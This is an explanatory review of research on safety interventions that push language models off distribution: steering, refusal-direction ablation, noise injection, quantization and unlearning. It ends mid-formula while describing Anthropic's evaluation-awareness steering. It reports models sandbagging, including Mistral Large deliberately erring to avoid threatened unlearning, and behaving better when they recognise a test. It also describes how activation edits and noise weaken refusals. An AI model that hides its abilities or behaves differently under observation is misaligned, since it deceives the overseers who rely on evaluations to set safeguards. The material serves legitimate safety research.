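# Side effects of safety interventions that push language models off distribution

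## How safety work moves a model away from its training conditions

Researchers often test or secure large language models by disturbing them. They add random numbers to a model's weights, push its activations in a chosen direction, retrain it to forget something, store it at lower precision, or alter the prompt before the model reads it. Each technique has a safety purpose, but each also puts the model off distribution, meaning that its input, activations or weights are in a state that training did not produce or prepare it for. Behaviour that developers trained and checked under ordinary conditions, such as declining to help with a crime, may not persist in that state. The side effects range from garbled text to compliance with requests the model used to decline, and some of them invalidate the test the researcher was trying to run.

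### From prompt to reply

A language model splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention adds information from earlier tokens to each token's vector, and a small network called an MLP transforms each vector separately and adds the result. The running total is called the residual stream, and the vectors the model computes along the way are its activations, each denoted h. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The weights W, which are the numbers in the matrices used for these computations, stay fixed while the model runs.

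Those weights come from training in stages. Pretraining on a very large body of text teaches the model to predict the next token, but does not specifically train it to refuse anything. Refusal comes from a later safety stage, and *Aligned but Fragile* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) summarises the usual methods. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare replies and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. Direct preference optimization learns from such comparisons without training a separate reward model. Constitutional AI replaces much of the human feedback with feedback from an AI that applies written principles. All three make fairly small adjustments to a model that already has its abilities from pretraining. The first few tokens of a reply mostly determine whether the model refuses, so a disturbance that changes one early token can change the whole answer.

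In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found that they could suppress or induce refusal in 13 open chat models, of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, by changing each model's activations along a single direction. To find this direction, they ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and averaged the activations for each set. The difference between the two averages gave a candidate vector for every layer and every token position after the instruction, and they kept the candidate that worked best on held-out prompts. When they removed the component of the activations along this direction, the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests. When they added the direction, the models refused harmless ones. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga can be dangerous.

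Later work has found that refusal involves more than a single direction. *Minionese* (2026) reviews a study that found whole families of directions able to control refusal, and another that separated a direction for harmfulness from the one for refusal, so that a model can still represent a request as harmful while it complies. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) extracted directions for 11 kinds of refusal and found them clearly distinct, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 (1 would mean the same direction, 0 unrelated ones). Yet adding any of the 11 had almost the same effect on behaviour, increasing refusals of both harmful and benign requests. Removing the safety direction left 30 to 50 percent of refusals in place for requests that were incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. The single direction is therefore effective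 for controlling refusal, even though it doesn't capture everything behind it, and any disturbance with a component along that direction can change refusal behaviour by accident.

### Five interventions in one notation

A model can be off distribution in its input, activations or weights. A prompt with random characters scattered through it is an unusual input. An activation vector that a researcher has edited by hand is an unusual activation, even if the prompt was ordinary. Weights are unusual when they differ from their values at the end of training.

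| Intervention | Change | Dose |
|---|---|---|
| Input perturbation | x → x′, where x is the prompt | Share of characters or words changed |
| Steering | h → h + αv, where v is the steering vector | Coefficient α |
| Noise injection | W → W + δ, with δ random (or random numbers added to h) | Scale of the noise |
| Quantization | W → Q(W), with rounding error E = Q(W) − W | Size of E |
| Unlearning | W → W′, by further training | Strength and length of that training |

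Input perturbation defends against attack prompts, many of which stop working when a few characters change. Steering can suppress a model's recognition that it is being tested (evaluation awareness), so testers can see how it behaves when it treats a situation as real. Noise injection can expose sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on a test of ability. Quantization reduces the computing resources needed for monitoring and testing. A 4-bit copy rounds each weight to one of sixteen values and takes up about a quarter of the original's memory. Unlearning aims to remove dangerous knowledge, such as knowledge about weapons, while leaving the rest intact.

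The three senses overlap because any change upstream also changes the activations. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) expresses this algebraically. A layer's linear step computes Wh + b, where W is the weight matrix, h is the input activation and b is a constant vector. Changing W by ΔW and b by Δb changes the output by Δh = ΔW·h + Δb. Steering is the special case in which only b changes, so it adds the same vector at every token. A change in the weights adds a vector that depends on h, so its effect differs from prompt to prompt. This is why rounding or noise can cause damage on some kinds of request but not others.

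Quantization is similar to adding noise. Since Q(W) = W + E, rounding adds an error E to the model's weights, but E is completely determined by the original weights and the rounding scheme, whereas δ is random. Unlearning fits this group less neatly because its weights do come from training, though from a short extra round with a very different aim. For unlearning, "off distribution" means away from the conditions of the original training.

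### States that no prompt can produce

Steering may produce behaviour that no user could bring about, and there is now a theorem about this concern.

A language model has a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length, so the number of possible prompts is huge but finite. Each prompt produces one activation vector at a given layer and token position. These vectors lie in a continuous space, so the states that prompts can reach are isolated points with gaps between them. Steering adds a vector αv to one of these points. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that the result is almost surely not another reachable point. "Non-surjective" means that the map from prompts to activations misses some states. "Almost surely" means with probability one. Exceptions exist, but they have zero volume, as a line has zero area in a plane.

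For a random v the count of points nearly settles the matter. Real steering vectors are not random, though. Researchers usually compute them as Arditi and colleagues did, as a difference between average activations, so v depends on the same weights as the states it is supposed to miss, and a coincidence could be built in. To rule that out, Mishra and colleagues extend a method from Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, who had proved that two different prompts almost surely never give the same activations. Take two prompts s and s′ and consider

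g(W) = ‖h(s′) − (h(s) + v)‖²,

the squared distance between the ordinary state on s′ and the steered state on s, as a function of the weights. (The coefficient α is absorbed into v.) A collision means g(W) = 0. The components of a transformer, the standard architecture of these models, are real-analytic functions of the weights: smooth enough that a power series reproduces them exactly around any point. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of no volume. So a single choice of weights with g(W) > 0 is enough to show that collisions are negligible, and Mishra and colleagues construct such choices by hand. Randomly chosen starting weights then miss the bad set with probability one, and, as Nikolaou and colleagues showed, any finite number of gradient descent steps keeps them out of it. Even a vector designed to force a match at one token fails at the next,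 where the two states almost surely part again.

The theorem's assumptions about the model and prompts are mild. The MLPs must use a smooth activation function such as GELU or tanh, the starting weights must come from a continuous distribution, and the two sets of prompts used to construct v must each contain at least two prompts, with some variety in length and wording. Its assumption of exact arithmetic is more restrictive, because it excludes quantization, and even ordinary 16-bit storage rounds numbers. A vector of 2,048 numbers at 16 bits each can take 2 to the power 32,768 values, which is fewer than the number of 2,000-token prompts over a vocabulary of 128,000. Some long prompts must therefore share exactly the same state on a real machine, and the theorem cannot strictly rule out that a steered state matches the state of one of them. The theorem also doesn't cover steered states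 that come close to a prompt's state without matching it, which Mishra and colleagues leave to future work.

Their experiments partly fill the gap. They used three chat models of about 0.5 to 1 billion parameters and a search procedure that tries every vocabulary token at each position until one reproduces the observed activation. The search recovered the original prompt from ordinary activations, but with steered activations it failed at the first token for every model and every prompt. A model with 4-bit weights gave the same result. The closest match to a steered activation was usually the original prompt, which produced the ordinary, unsteered answer when run. They also tried long prompts with up to 64 worked examples, which can change a model's behaviour in much the same way as steering. As the number of examples grew, the activations moved further from the steered ones, so similar behaviour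 came from different internal activations. The experiments could not search all prompts, but they make it hard to argue that success with steering reveals a weakness someone could exploit through prompts alone.

An altered prompt x′ is still a prompt, however strange it looks, so its activations are reachable by definition. The model may still behave badly, since jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals) also produce reachable activations, but some user could encounter any failure that an altered prompt causes. Changing the weights, for example by rounding them, replaces the map from prompts to activations. All the states of a rounded model are reachable in that model, but its later layers may not handle them properly because training fitted those layers to slightly different inputs.

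### Unreachable is not the same as harmful

The theorem applies to small values of α as well as large ones. A push too small to change any word of the output still puts the model in a state that no prompt can produce, so unreachability alone cannot cause the damage.

A more useful idea is the activation manifold. Xu and colleagues assume that, on inputs a model handles well, its activations lie on or near a thin, low-dimensional region of activation space, and that the remaining layers decode a vector less reliably the further it is from that region. They distinguish a steering vector's effect on the model's tendency towards the target behaviour from its effect on the model's ability to answer the request coherently. On their account, the loss of coherence comes mainly from distance off the manifold, so it grows with stronger steering. The manifold is a hypothesis that fits their curves well,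 but nobody has mapped its boundary for a real model.

The distance a change moves a vector only partly determines its effect. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, distinguish harmless departures from "pernicious" ones. A change is harmless if it lies in a direction that the later layers ignore, because the output stays the same however far the vector moves. A pernicious change activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on all natural inputs.

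One example is small enough to check by hand. A toy network sorts four-number vectors into class A or class B, and a total output above zero means A. One of its three units computes h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄ and outputs the result if it is positive, or zero otherwise. The natural A vectors are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and the natural B vectors are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The unit outputs zero for all four. Subtracting the average B vector from the average A vector gives a standard steering vector, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first B vector gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), for which the unit outputs 0.5. The network classifies this vector as A, as intended, but through a unit that no natural A input activates. If the network has a further layer, the same edit can produce the expected class in one context and an unrelated third class in another, so an intervention that works on the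 tested prompts can fail on others.

Measuring how far an edited vector lies from natural ones can fail to reveal that an intervention succeeded through the wrong mechanism. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models of up to 7 billion parameters, so that they knew which interventions relied on them. The pathways were inactive on every benchmark prompt. They scored each detector by how often it ranked a wrong-mechanism success above a genuine one, where 0.5 is chance. On a task about gendered pronouns, two standard distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46, so the interventions that worked for the wrong reason were, if anything, closer to natural activations. Another test holds later units to their natural range and measures how much of the decision disappears. It scored 0.82 to 1.00 when individual units left that range, but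 became unreliable when only the combination of units was unnatural.

Liu and Chen planted the pathways themselves, so their scores are weak evidence of how common such pathways are. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, they found almost no reliance on out-of-range units. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, one deliberately restricted type of intervention produced candidates, which made up about 30 percent of its successes on a grammar task. Researchers therefore cannot infer the harm from how far a model departs from its training conditions and have to measure what the model does.

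### Measuring a side effect and finding its cause

Safety interventions repeatedly cause five kinds of damage. The model may produce incoherent text that is repetitive, off topic or plain noise. It may refuse fewer harmful requests, which raises its attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that it fulfils under a given test. It may refuse harmless requests (over-refusal). It may get worse at ordinary tasks. The intervention may also make a test result misleading, because the altered model no longer represents the one the test was meant to assess. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) groups the effects of steering in a similar way, into language quality, task capabilities, and safety and reliability.

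Perplexity (how badly a model predicts ordinary text), ability and attack success have to be measured together, because a change in one can be mistaken for a change in another. Liu and colleagues tracked all three while disturbing Llama-3-8B-Instruct in several ways. The undisturbed model had a perplexity of 8.3, which rose to 22.3 under the strongest activation noise. At that noise level, a test that looks only for stock refusal phrases put attack success at 56 percent, up from 32 percent at the next lower level. A classifier that judges whether the reply carries out the request showed a slight fall, from 26 to 23 percent. A likely reason is that incoherent replies contain neither a refusal phrase nor usable help, so the phrase test counts them as successful attacks and the classifier does not.

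The same experiments show why a before-and-after difference is hard to interpret. Rounding the weights to 4 bits raised attack success, as judged by the classifier, from 10.7 to 21.0 percent, while perplexity rose only to 9.0. The mildest weight noise raised perplexity more, to 10.4, but raised attack success less, to 14.7 percent. The two disturbances may have moved the weights by different amounts, and each figure depends on many individual replies that could have gone either way, so the comparison doesn't establish that rounding is especially bad for refusal.

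Because individual replies are unsteady, the comparison needs to be paired, with the original and altered models answering the same prompts. Suppose that out of n prompts, b change from refusal to compliance and c change from compliance to refusal. The paired shift is (b − c)/n, the net change in the compliance rate. Churn is (b + c)/n, the share of prompts whose label changed, and it can be much larger than the shift. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared small chat models with their own 8-bit copies, which predict text almost exactly as well as the originals. In Qwen2.5-3B, with 562 harmful requests and the opening words of a compliant reply already filled in, churn was 9.6 percent and the shift was 0.7 percentage points. About 29 prompts changed from refusal to compliance and 25 changed back the other way. Running the same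 weights twice gave identical text, so randomness in the software did not cause these changes. The tiny change in the weights had altered an early token in some replies, which changed the text that followed. Counting only the 29 new compliances could misleadingly suggest that the 8-bit copy was much less safe than the original.

When a paired shift exceeds this background, the particular steering vector or rounding error may be weakening refusal, or any perturbation of that size might do the same. A matched control, which is a random or altered perturbation of the same size as the real one, can distinguish these explanations. For quantization, Kaya built three kinds of control from the rounding error E: its mirror image, W − E; copies with the values of E shuffled within small groups of weights; and Gaussian noise scaled to the size of E in each row of the matrix. If the shuffled and random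 versions move refusal as the real error does, the model is fragile to disturbances of that size. If their effects average out near zero, as they did in the two models where Kaya found a shift, the pattern of the error is responsible. For steering, the control is a random vector of the same length as v; for an altered prompt, it is an equal number of random edits. A single random perturbation can move a refusal rate by several points in either direction, so one draw is not enough, and Kaya used six.

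## Random noise that exposes hidden ability and weakens refusal

Random noise can serve as a control for another intervention or as a test in its own right. Governments and AI companies use capability tests to decide how dangerous a model is and what restrictions it needs. A developer may therefore have a reason to make a model look weaker than it is, and a model that reasons about its own deployment may underperform unprompted. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, proposed detecting both kinds of deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging, by adding Gaussian noise to the model's weights. Noise should lower the score of a model that is already doing its best. In a sandbagging model, noise may disable whatever is suppressing the ability before it damages the ability itself, which would raise the score.

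### The noise test

The tester needs permission to change the weights but does not have to understand them. For each weight, the tester draws a random number from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, adds it, and runs the benchmark on the altered copy. Tice and colleagues did this at every dose from 0 to 0.01 in steps of 0.0001, with fresh random numbers each time. They stopped at 0.01 because their models became incoherent beyond it. One pass through all the doses is a trial, and five trials make a test, so a test involves about 500 noised copies. The result is the improvement ratio

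φ = m / b,

where b is the score without noise and m is the best score of any noised copy. The final figure is the highest ratio from the five trials.

Because m is the best of hundreds of scores, luck pushes the ratio φ a little above 1 even for a model that hides no ability. Since no score can exceed 100 percent, φ can't exceed 1/b, so a model that hides most of its ability can produce a far larger ratio than one that hides a little.

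For some models, Tice and colleagues used a faster method based on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which represents a change to a weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. They filled the thin matrices with random numbers of standard deviation s = r^¼·√σ, where r, the number of columns in one matrix and rows in the other, was 8. They present this as equivalent to direct noise of size σ, but the conversion rests partly on an assumed scaling rule. Each entry of the product is a sum of r random products and has standard deviation √r·s², or r·σ. Unless the software scales the result down, each weight therefore moves about eight times as far as it would under direct noise. In a check on Llama-3-8B, the two methods gave largely overlapping curves, so the conversion seems to work in practice. Still, σ values should be compared only within one method,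 since the same σ may not move the weights equally far in another.

The experiments covered eight base models, from small Phi-3 models to Mistral Large (about 120 billion parameters). The main benchmarks were MMLU (general knowledge), AI2 (school science), WMDP (knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber weapons) and GSM8k (multi-step school mathematics problems). Tice and colleagues produced sandbagging in three ways. They told some models to answer badly. They also used two password-locked models, which had been fine-tuned earlier to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. They gave Mistral Large a reason to do badly without telling it to.

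| Model and benchmark | Kind of sandbagging | φ when honest | φ when sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, WMDP | Instructed | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| Llama-3-8B, GSM8k | Instructed | 1.14 | 1.80 |
| Mistral-7B, AI2 | Instructed | 1.07 | 2.44 |
| Phi-3-medium, AI2 | Instructed | 1.03 | 10.29 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, MMLU | Instructed | 1.03 | 1.56 |
| DeepSeek Math 7B, GSM8k | Password-locked | 1.00 | 5.00 |
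| Mistral-7B, WMDP | Password-locked | 1.01 | 3.12 |
| Mistral Large, 30 GSM8k problems | Given a reason | 1.08 | 1.52 |

Across all the combinations tested, honest ratios ran from 1.00 to 1.14 and sandbagging ratios from 1.18 to 10.29, leaving a gap of only 0.04 between the two ranges. A simple classifier given only φ was about 96 percent accurate on models it had not been trained on.

Some of the larger ratios are hard to interpret because a model told to answer wrongly can score below chance, which is 25 percent on questions with four options. Phi-3-medium's ratio of 10.29 on AI2 means that it scored below 10 percent without noise. Noise that only made it guess at random would have multiplied that score by 2.5 or more without revealing any knowledge. Guessing is unlikely to explain a tenfold gain, but it could explain the same model's ratios of 2.6 on WMDP and 2.3 on MMLU. The GSM8k results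 are safer evidence because a model has to produce a number, and a random guess is almost never right. Sandbagging models still improved by factors of 1.5 to 5 on that benchmark.

The effect also varies with the random draw. A single trial on a sandbagging model beat the best honest trial 82 percent of the time on average, but only 61 percent for Llama-3-8B and 58 percent on GSM8k. Each trial was the best of about a hundred noised copies, so one copy at one noise level would be much less dependable. Tice and colleagues also drew 100 noise vectors at the best noise level for each of three sandbagging models. The best score was still rising at the hundredth draw or levelled off only near the model's honest score, and the rate of improvement differed between models. A tester who sees no gain therefore can't tell whether the model is honest or the draws were unlucky.

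### Mistral Large and the developer's note

A prompt or a fine-tuning run made most of these models sandbag, so the Mistral Large experiment is the most interesting of the set. Tice and colleagues adapted it from a scenario by Meinke and colleagues in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and OpenAI's o1 underperformed. In the system prompt, they asked Mistral Large for its "absolute maximum capabilities". While looking up how to format its answers, the model found a developer's note. According to the note, if the model scored above 5 percent on arithmetic, the developers would withhold it and use unlearning to remove its knowledge of arithmetic.

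Mistral Large solved about 20 of the 30 problems in this setting. In its written reasoning, it often cited the note as its reason for making a deliberate mistake. Two copies with added noise solved all 30. In the control condition, the note instead threatened consequences for scoring below 95 percent, and noise improved the best score by less than 8 percent.

The scenario was fragile even without noise. The model returned to full performance when the researchers removed a short phrase telling it that its answers were being monitored. Its response to the note was also inconsistent, since it scored 67 percent, far above the 5 percent that would have kept it safe under the note's terms. The two copies with perfect scores went straight to the arithmetic without mentioning the note in their reasoning, rather than weighing the incentive and rejecting it.

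That last detail suggests that the noise may simply have stopped the model from using the note. To underperform, the model has to read the note, connect it to the question and act on it, and pretraining drills these skills far less heavily than those needed for school arithmetic. The same explanation could hold for the models instructed to do badly, since their sandbagging is a form of instruction-following. A noised copy that ignores a developer's note might also ignore a system prompt instruction to avoid dangerous subjects.

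Tice and colleagues acknowledge that the method works only where noise disrupts the sandbagging more than the ability under test. They expect weaker results on harder tasks such as software engineering, where the ability may be fragile. They also had only this one case of a model sandbagging without being instructed or specially trained to do so.

### A harder test with disguised models

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested detection methods against people trying to defeat them. The project brought together the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests advanced models), the research organisation FAR.AI and the AI company Anthropic. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to work out which were sandbagging and on which tasks, without knowing how the models had been trained.

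Two of the five models, Cedar and Oak, were sandbaggers. The red team made both from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct by training it to imitate the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct unless a password was present. Cedar underperformed on many tasks, and Oak only on capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model hunts for hidden text on a computer system. The other three were benign, but two had odd habits, such as double negatives or sudden changes of language, meant to make them look suspicious.

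After 160 person-hours of reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining activations, the blue team classified only one of the five models correctly. It was suspicious of all three benign models and recommended deploying only Cedar. In a second phase, when it was allowed to train the models, it classified two correctly.

Taylor and colleagues tested noise only after the contest, when they already knew the answers, and of the contest models they tested only Cedar and Oak. They added low-rank noise through randomly filled LoRA adapters, increased the amount step by step, and repeated the sweep with several random seeds. They then divided the best accuracy at any noise level and seed by the average accuracy without noise. The noise roughly doubled the scores of models instructed to underperform, much as Tice and colleagues had found. For Cedar and Oak, the average ratio was 1.09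 on tasks where they were sandbagging and 1.04 on tasks where they performed well. The difference of 0.06 was statistically significant but smaller than the spread of results within either group (0.12 and 0.08).

Part of the drop in the ratio from 2 to 1.09 comes from how the ratio is calculated. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, Cedar scored 75 percent without its password and 90 percent with it. A score of 75 percent cannot double, and recovering everything the password unlocks would give a ratio of only 1.2. Cedar's best ratio on that benchmark was 1.25, so some noised copies may have recovered most or all of the hidden ability. Small ratios therefore partly reflect how little Cedar was hiding, and a model that sandbags subtly will always show a smaller ratio than one that sandbags crudely.

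The more serious problem is that noise often raised Cedar's scores even when the researchers supplied the password, though usually by a little less. An unlocked Cedar is a good control because it has the same weights as a locked one but no longer sandbags. To find out why its scores rose, Taylor and colleagues compared each gain with how far the model fell short of the original Llama-3.3-70B on the same task. The two were strongly correlated (r = 0.74), and the relationship was about the same with and without the password. Oak, for example, scored 80 percent on BIG-Bench Hard whether or not it had its password, against 88 percent for the original. The red team had not meant it to sandbag there, so the shortfall was presumably an accident of fine-tuning, yet noise raised the score significantly.

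A gain under noise may thus mean only that the tester had elicited the model's ability poorly. That counts against the method if the test is meant to catch deception, because gains in a model that isn't deceiving anyone are false alarms. But when the aim is to find out how capable the model could be, any ability that noise uncovers is relevant, however it came to be hidden. Taylor and colleagues lean towards this second aim and think that removing underperformance may be more practical than proving it was deliberate.

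Fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration of a task worked better for that purpose, though. It raised Cedar from 75 to 92 percent on BIG-Bench Hard, slightly above its score with the password, and fully recovered every hidden ability in the game. But it also caused false alarms. For instance, it raised the benign model Baobab from 55 to 65 percent on a set of difficult science questions. It also overstated Oak's sandbagging, adding about 36 points on the capture-the-flag exercises, where the password added only 13.

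Testing with noise also takes a lot of compute, because the tester has to rerun the whole benchmark at many doses and with many seeds. The burden is small for multiple-choice questions but large when a model has to operate a computer over many steps. The capture-the-flag test had 78 exercises, so the 500 copies in the procedure of Tice and colleagues would require about 39,000 attempts. One remaining advantage of noise is that it needs no correct demonstration, which nobody may be able to supply for open-ended work such as research.

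### The same noise lowers refusals

The noise test does not target sandbagging specifically. Safety training changes a model only slightly, and random noise may disrupt those changes too. Shahani, Miandoab and Scheutz (2025), in *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails*, found that Gaussian noise in a model's activations weakens its refusals. The experiments by Liu and colleagues allow a comparison between noise in the activations and noise in the weights. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they scaled activation noise to the activations' usual standard deviation, so a dose of 0.08 means noise with 8 percent of that standard deviation. They measured attack success with their request classifier, their check for stock refusal phrases and a second safety classifier, Llama Guard.

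| Noise in Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Perplexity | Average accuracy on 11 ability tests | Attack success, request classifier | Attack success, Llama Guard | Attack success, phrase check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3 | 67.8% | 10.7% | 8.3% | 13.3% |
| Weights, middle dose | 13.9 | 62.3% | 15.7% | 15.3% | 21.7% |
| Weights, highest dose | 20.8 | 59.9% | 16.7% | 22.3% | 28.3% |
| Activations, dose 0.08 | 12.3 | 60.6% | 20.3% | 19.3% | 23.7% |
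| Activations, dose 0.10 | 15.9 | 56.9% | 25.7% | 37.3% | 31.5% |

Activation noise at a dose of 0.08 nearly doubled the share of harmful requests that the model carried out, while lowering its average accuracy on ordinary tests by about seven points. The model also became less fluent, with perplexity rising by half, but it could still answer.

Activation noise also weakened refusals more than weight noise did for a similar loss of fluency. At a dose of 0.08, activation noise left perplexity lower than the middle dose of weight noise did, but attack success was higher on all three measures. The results were mixed when the two were matched on accuracy, which fell about as much at the highest dose of weight noise as at the 0.08 dose of activation noise. Activation noise was still worse on the request classifier, but weight noise was worse on Llama Guard and the phrase check. Perplexity was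 20.8 at that dose of weight noise, so broken text may explain some of the disagreement.

Timing may explain a difference between weight noise and activation noise. Noise in the weights is fixed once the tester has made the copy, whereas code that adds noise to activations usually draws new numbers at every token. Refusal is mostly decided in the first few tokens, and fresh noise at each one gives several separate chances to change whether the model refuses. None of these experiments tested this explanation directly.

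The result does not carry over to every model. Qwen2-7B-Instruct carried out 29.7 percent of the harmful requests without noise. The highest dose of weight noise nearly tripled its perplexity, to 22.1, but attack success on the request classifier fell to 24.9 percent. Activation noise raised attack success by less than one point at a dose of 0.10 and by about four points at 0.15. The high starting rate does not fully explain these small increases, because a dose of 0.15 added only three points even after extra safety training had lowered the rate to 11 percent. How easily noise weakens refusal seems to depend a good deal on the model.

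### The safety basin

An earlier finding seems to conflict with this. In 2024, Peng and colleagues reported in *Navigating the Safety Landscape* that small random changes to an aligned model's weights leave it about as safe as before. They called the region of weights where this holds a "safety basin".

Much of the apparent conflict concerns where the noise is added and how much is used. The basin is a region of weights, so it doesn't predict the effect of noise in activations. For weight noise, the Llama-3-8B results fit the idea fairly well if safety can decline slightly within the basin. Attack success on the request classifier was 14.7 percent at the lowest noise level and only 16.7 percent at twice that level. An increase of six points from the starting level is not negligible for a safety test, but it is not a sudden collapse in safety.

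The apparent edge of a basin can depend on how attack success is measured. Liu and colleagues added even more weight noise to a further-trained version of the same model, which raised perplexity from about 22 to 64. Compared with the next lower noise level, attack success rose from 15 to 32 percent when measured by the phrase check, but went from 12 to 11 percent when measured by the request classifier. As with strong activation noise, the phrase check was probably counting broken text as compliance.

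The findings also differ partly because the claim that safety survives small changes describes how noised models usually behave, whereas the sandbagging test selects exceptions by keeping the best of hundreds of copies. Both findings can be right about the same model. Suppose 95 of 100 copies refuse as usual and five refuse far less. The average hardly changes, but a tester who picks the copy with the highest score on dangerous questions may well pick one of the five.

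### Training refusals to withstand noise

If refusals give way to noise because training never exposed the model to it, more training might help. Ordinary safety training lowers the loss f(θ), a measure of how badly a model with weights θ does on examples of safe behaviour. It takes no account of what happens at nearby weights. Liu and colleagues define the robustness gap as

Rob(θ) = E[f(θ + ρv)] − f(θ),

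where v is random Gaussian noise, ρ sets its size and E is the average over many draws. A wide gap means that the model behaves well at its exact weights and worse close by.

To narrow the gap, they added a short second stage of training that uses zeroth-order optimization. Standard training calculates the slope of the loss directly. A zeroth-order method estimates it by trying the model with a small random change, trying it again with the opposite change, and comparing the two losses:

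g = [f(θ + βv) − f(θ − βv)] / (2β) · v.

The weights then move a small step against g. The method evaluates the loss only at disturbed weights, so it in effect lowers the average loss over a neighbourhood instead of the loss at one point. Liu and colleagues prove that a single small step like this narrows the expected gap if ordinary training has fully converged first. A real run of 100 training steps may not meet that condition, so the argument depends on the experiments.

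In those experiments, Llama-3-8B-Instruct received 100 steps of ordinary safety training, then 10 zeroth-order steps restricted to the layers where noise or rounding had damaged safe behaviour most. Ordinary training reduced attack success without noise from 10.7 to 6.7 percent, and also reduced the rates under noise. The following table shows how much noise adds, calculated as each model's attack success rate with noise minus its rate without, using the request classifier.

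| Noise | Original model | After ordinary safety training | After the zeroth-order steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, highest dose | +6.0 points | +5.3 | +3.7 |
| Activations, dose 0.08 | +9.7 points | +8.7 | +6.7 |
| Activations, dose 0.10 | +15.0 points | +14.4 | +12.9 |

Ordinary training made the model safer overall, but noise still added nearly as much harm as before. The zeroth-order steps reduced that increase by between one and a half and two points, which is a small gain. Many of the published rates differ by multiples of a third of a point, which implies about 300 requests, so an improvement of two points is about six requests. The paper also reports attack success for the same setting as 13.7 percent in one place and 13.0 percent in another, a difference about a third as large as the gain. The effect also depended on which layers the zeroth-order steps covered. When they covered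 the whole model, attack success under the highest level of weight noise did not change.

The second stage added about two and a half minutes to nineteen minutes of ordinary training and barely changed perplexity or ability. It is a plausible way to make refusals a little sturdier, but at a noise dose of 0.10 the refined model still carried out 19.9 percent of harmful requests, compared with 7.0 percent without noise. Success on a larger scale could also make the noise test for sandbagging less effective, because the test relies on unwanted behaviour being fragile and the training might make all of a model's learned behaviour resistant to noise.

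### Hidden ability or failed refusal

Adding noise to a model can raise its score on questions about dangerous subjects for two reasons. The model may have been sandbagging, which means deliberately hiding its ability. Or it may have been refusing to answer, as it was trained to do for safety, and the noise weakened its refusals as a side effect.

Tice and colleagues' results offer some evidence that refusals do little to lower honest models' scores on multiple-choice tests. If refusals had been lowering scores on WMDP, which tests weapons-related knowledge, noise should have helped these models more there than on MMLU, which tests general knowledge. Noise raised their best scores by 1 to 7 percent on WMDP and by 0 to 6 percent on MMLU, a difference too small to suggest much suppressed knowledge. But the prompts asked for a single letter, and a model may give a letter where it would decline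 to write out instructions. Refusals are therefore more likely to affect scores on tests that ask for full written answers.

A fall in refusals also doesn't show that a tester has reached a model's hidden abilities, because a model can stop refusing and still sandbag. During the auditing game, the blue team trained models to comply with harmful requests, and their refusal rates soon fell almost to zero. Neither Cedar nor Oak did any better on the capability tests, and scores generally declined. Taylor and colleagues note that earlier studies had recovered hidden abilities in this way, often with training examples closer to the task. In these two models, however, the sandbagging evidently had a separate cause from the refusals.

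Counting refusals and wrong answers separately can often help distinguish hidden ability from weakened refusal. Suppose a model answers 100 questions on dangerous chemistry, getting 40 right and 30 wrong and refusing 30. After noise is added, it gets 55 right, an improvement ratio of about 1.4. If refusals fall to 10 and wrong answers rise to 35, its accuracy on the questions it attempts rises only from 57 to 61 percent, and nearly all of the gain comes from answering more often. If it still refuses 30 questions but gets only 15 wrong, its accuracy on attempted questions rises to 79 percent. That pattern suggests the model had ability it wasn't showing, but not whether it was hiding that ability or the tester had failed to elicit it.

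## Steering a model to stop treating a test as a test

Even if a model hides no ability, a test can be misleading if the model behaves well only because it recognises the test. Noise would disrupt this evaluation awareness along with everything else, while steering lets testers suppress it more selectively and then repeat the test. If the model now behaves worse, its earlier good behaviour may have depended on evaluation awareness. However, the unnatural state that steering creates may instead have caused the bad behaviour.

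### How Anthropic chose what to suppress

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a safety document released with the model, describes experiments with 14 steering vectors. Ten came from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. Each feature gets a label based on the kinds of text that activate it. Anthropic compared an early snapshot of the model with the final one and looked for features that had become more active on tests of misbehaviour. Four looked related to evaluation awareness. Their labels were "fake or suspicious content", "fictional content and entities", "machine-generated text" and "rationalism and AI safety". The researchers found six more by less systematic means, such as checking which features were active when the model mentioned being tested.

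Each of the other four vectors was the difference between the activations at the last token of a pair of prompts. One pair used the same sentence to announce either a fictional scenario or a real one. Another described the assistant as either undergoing testing or having a conversation with a user.

To inhibit an SAE feature, the researchers subtracted it at every token:

h → h − s·N·u,

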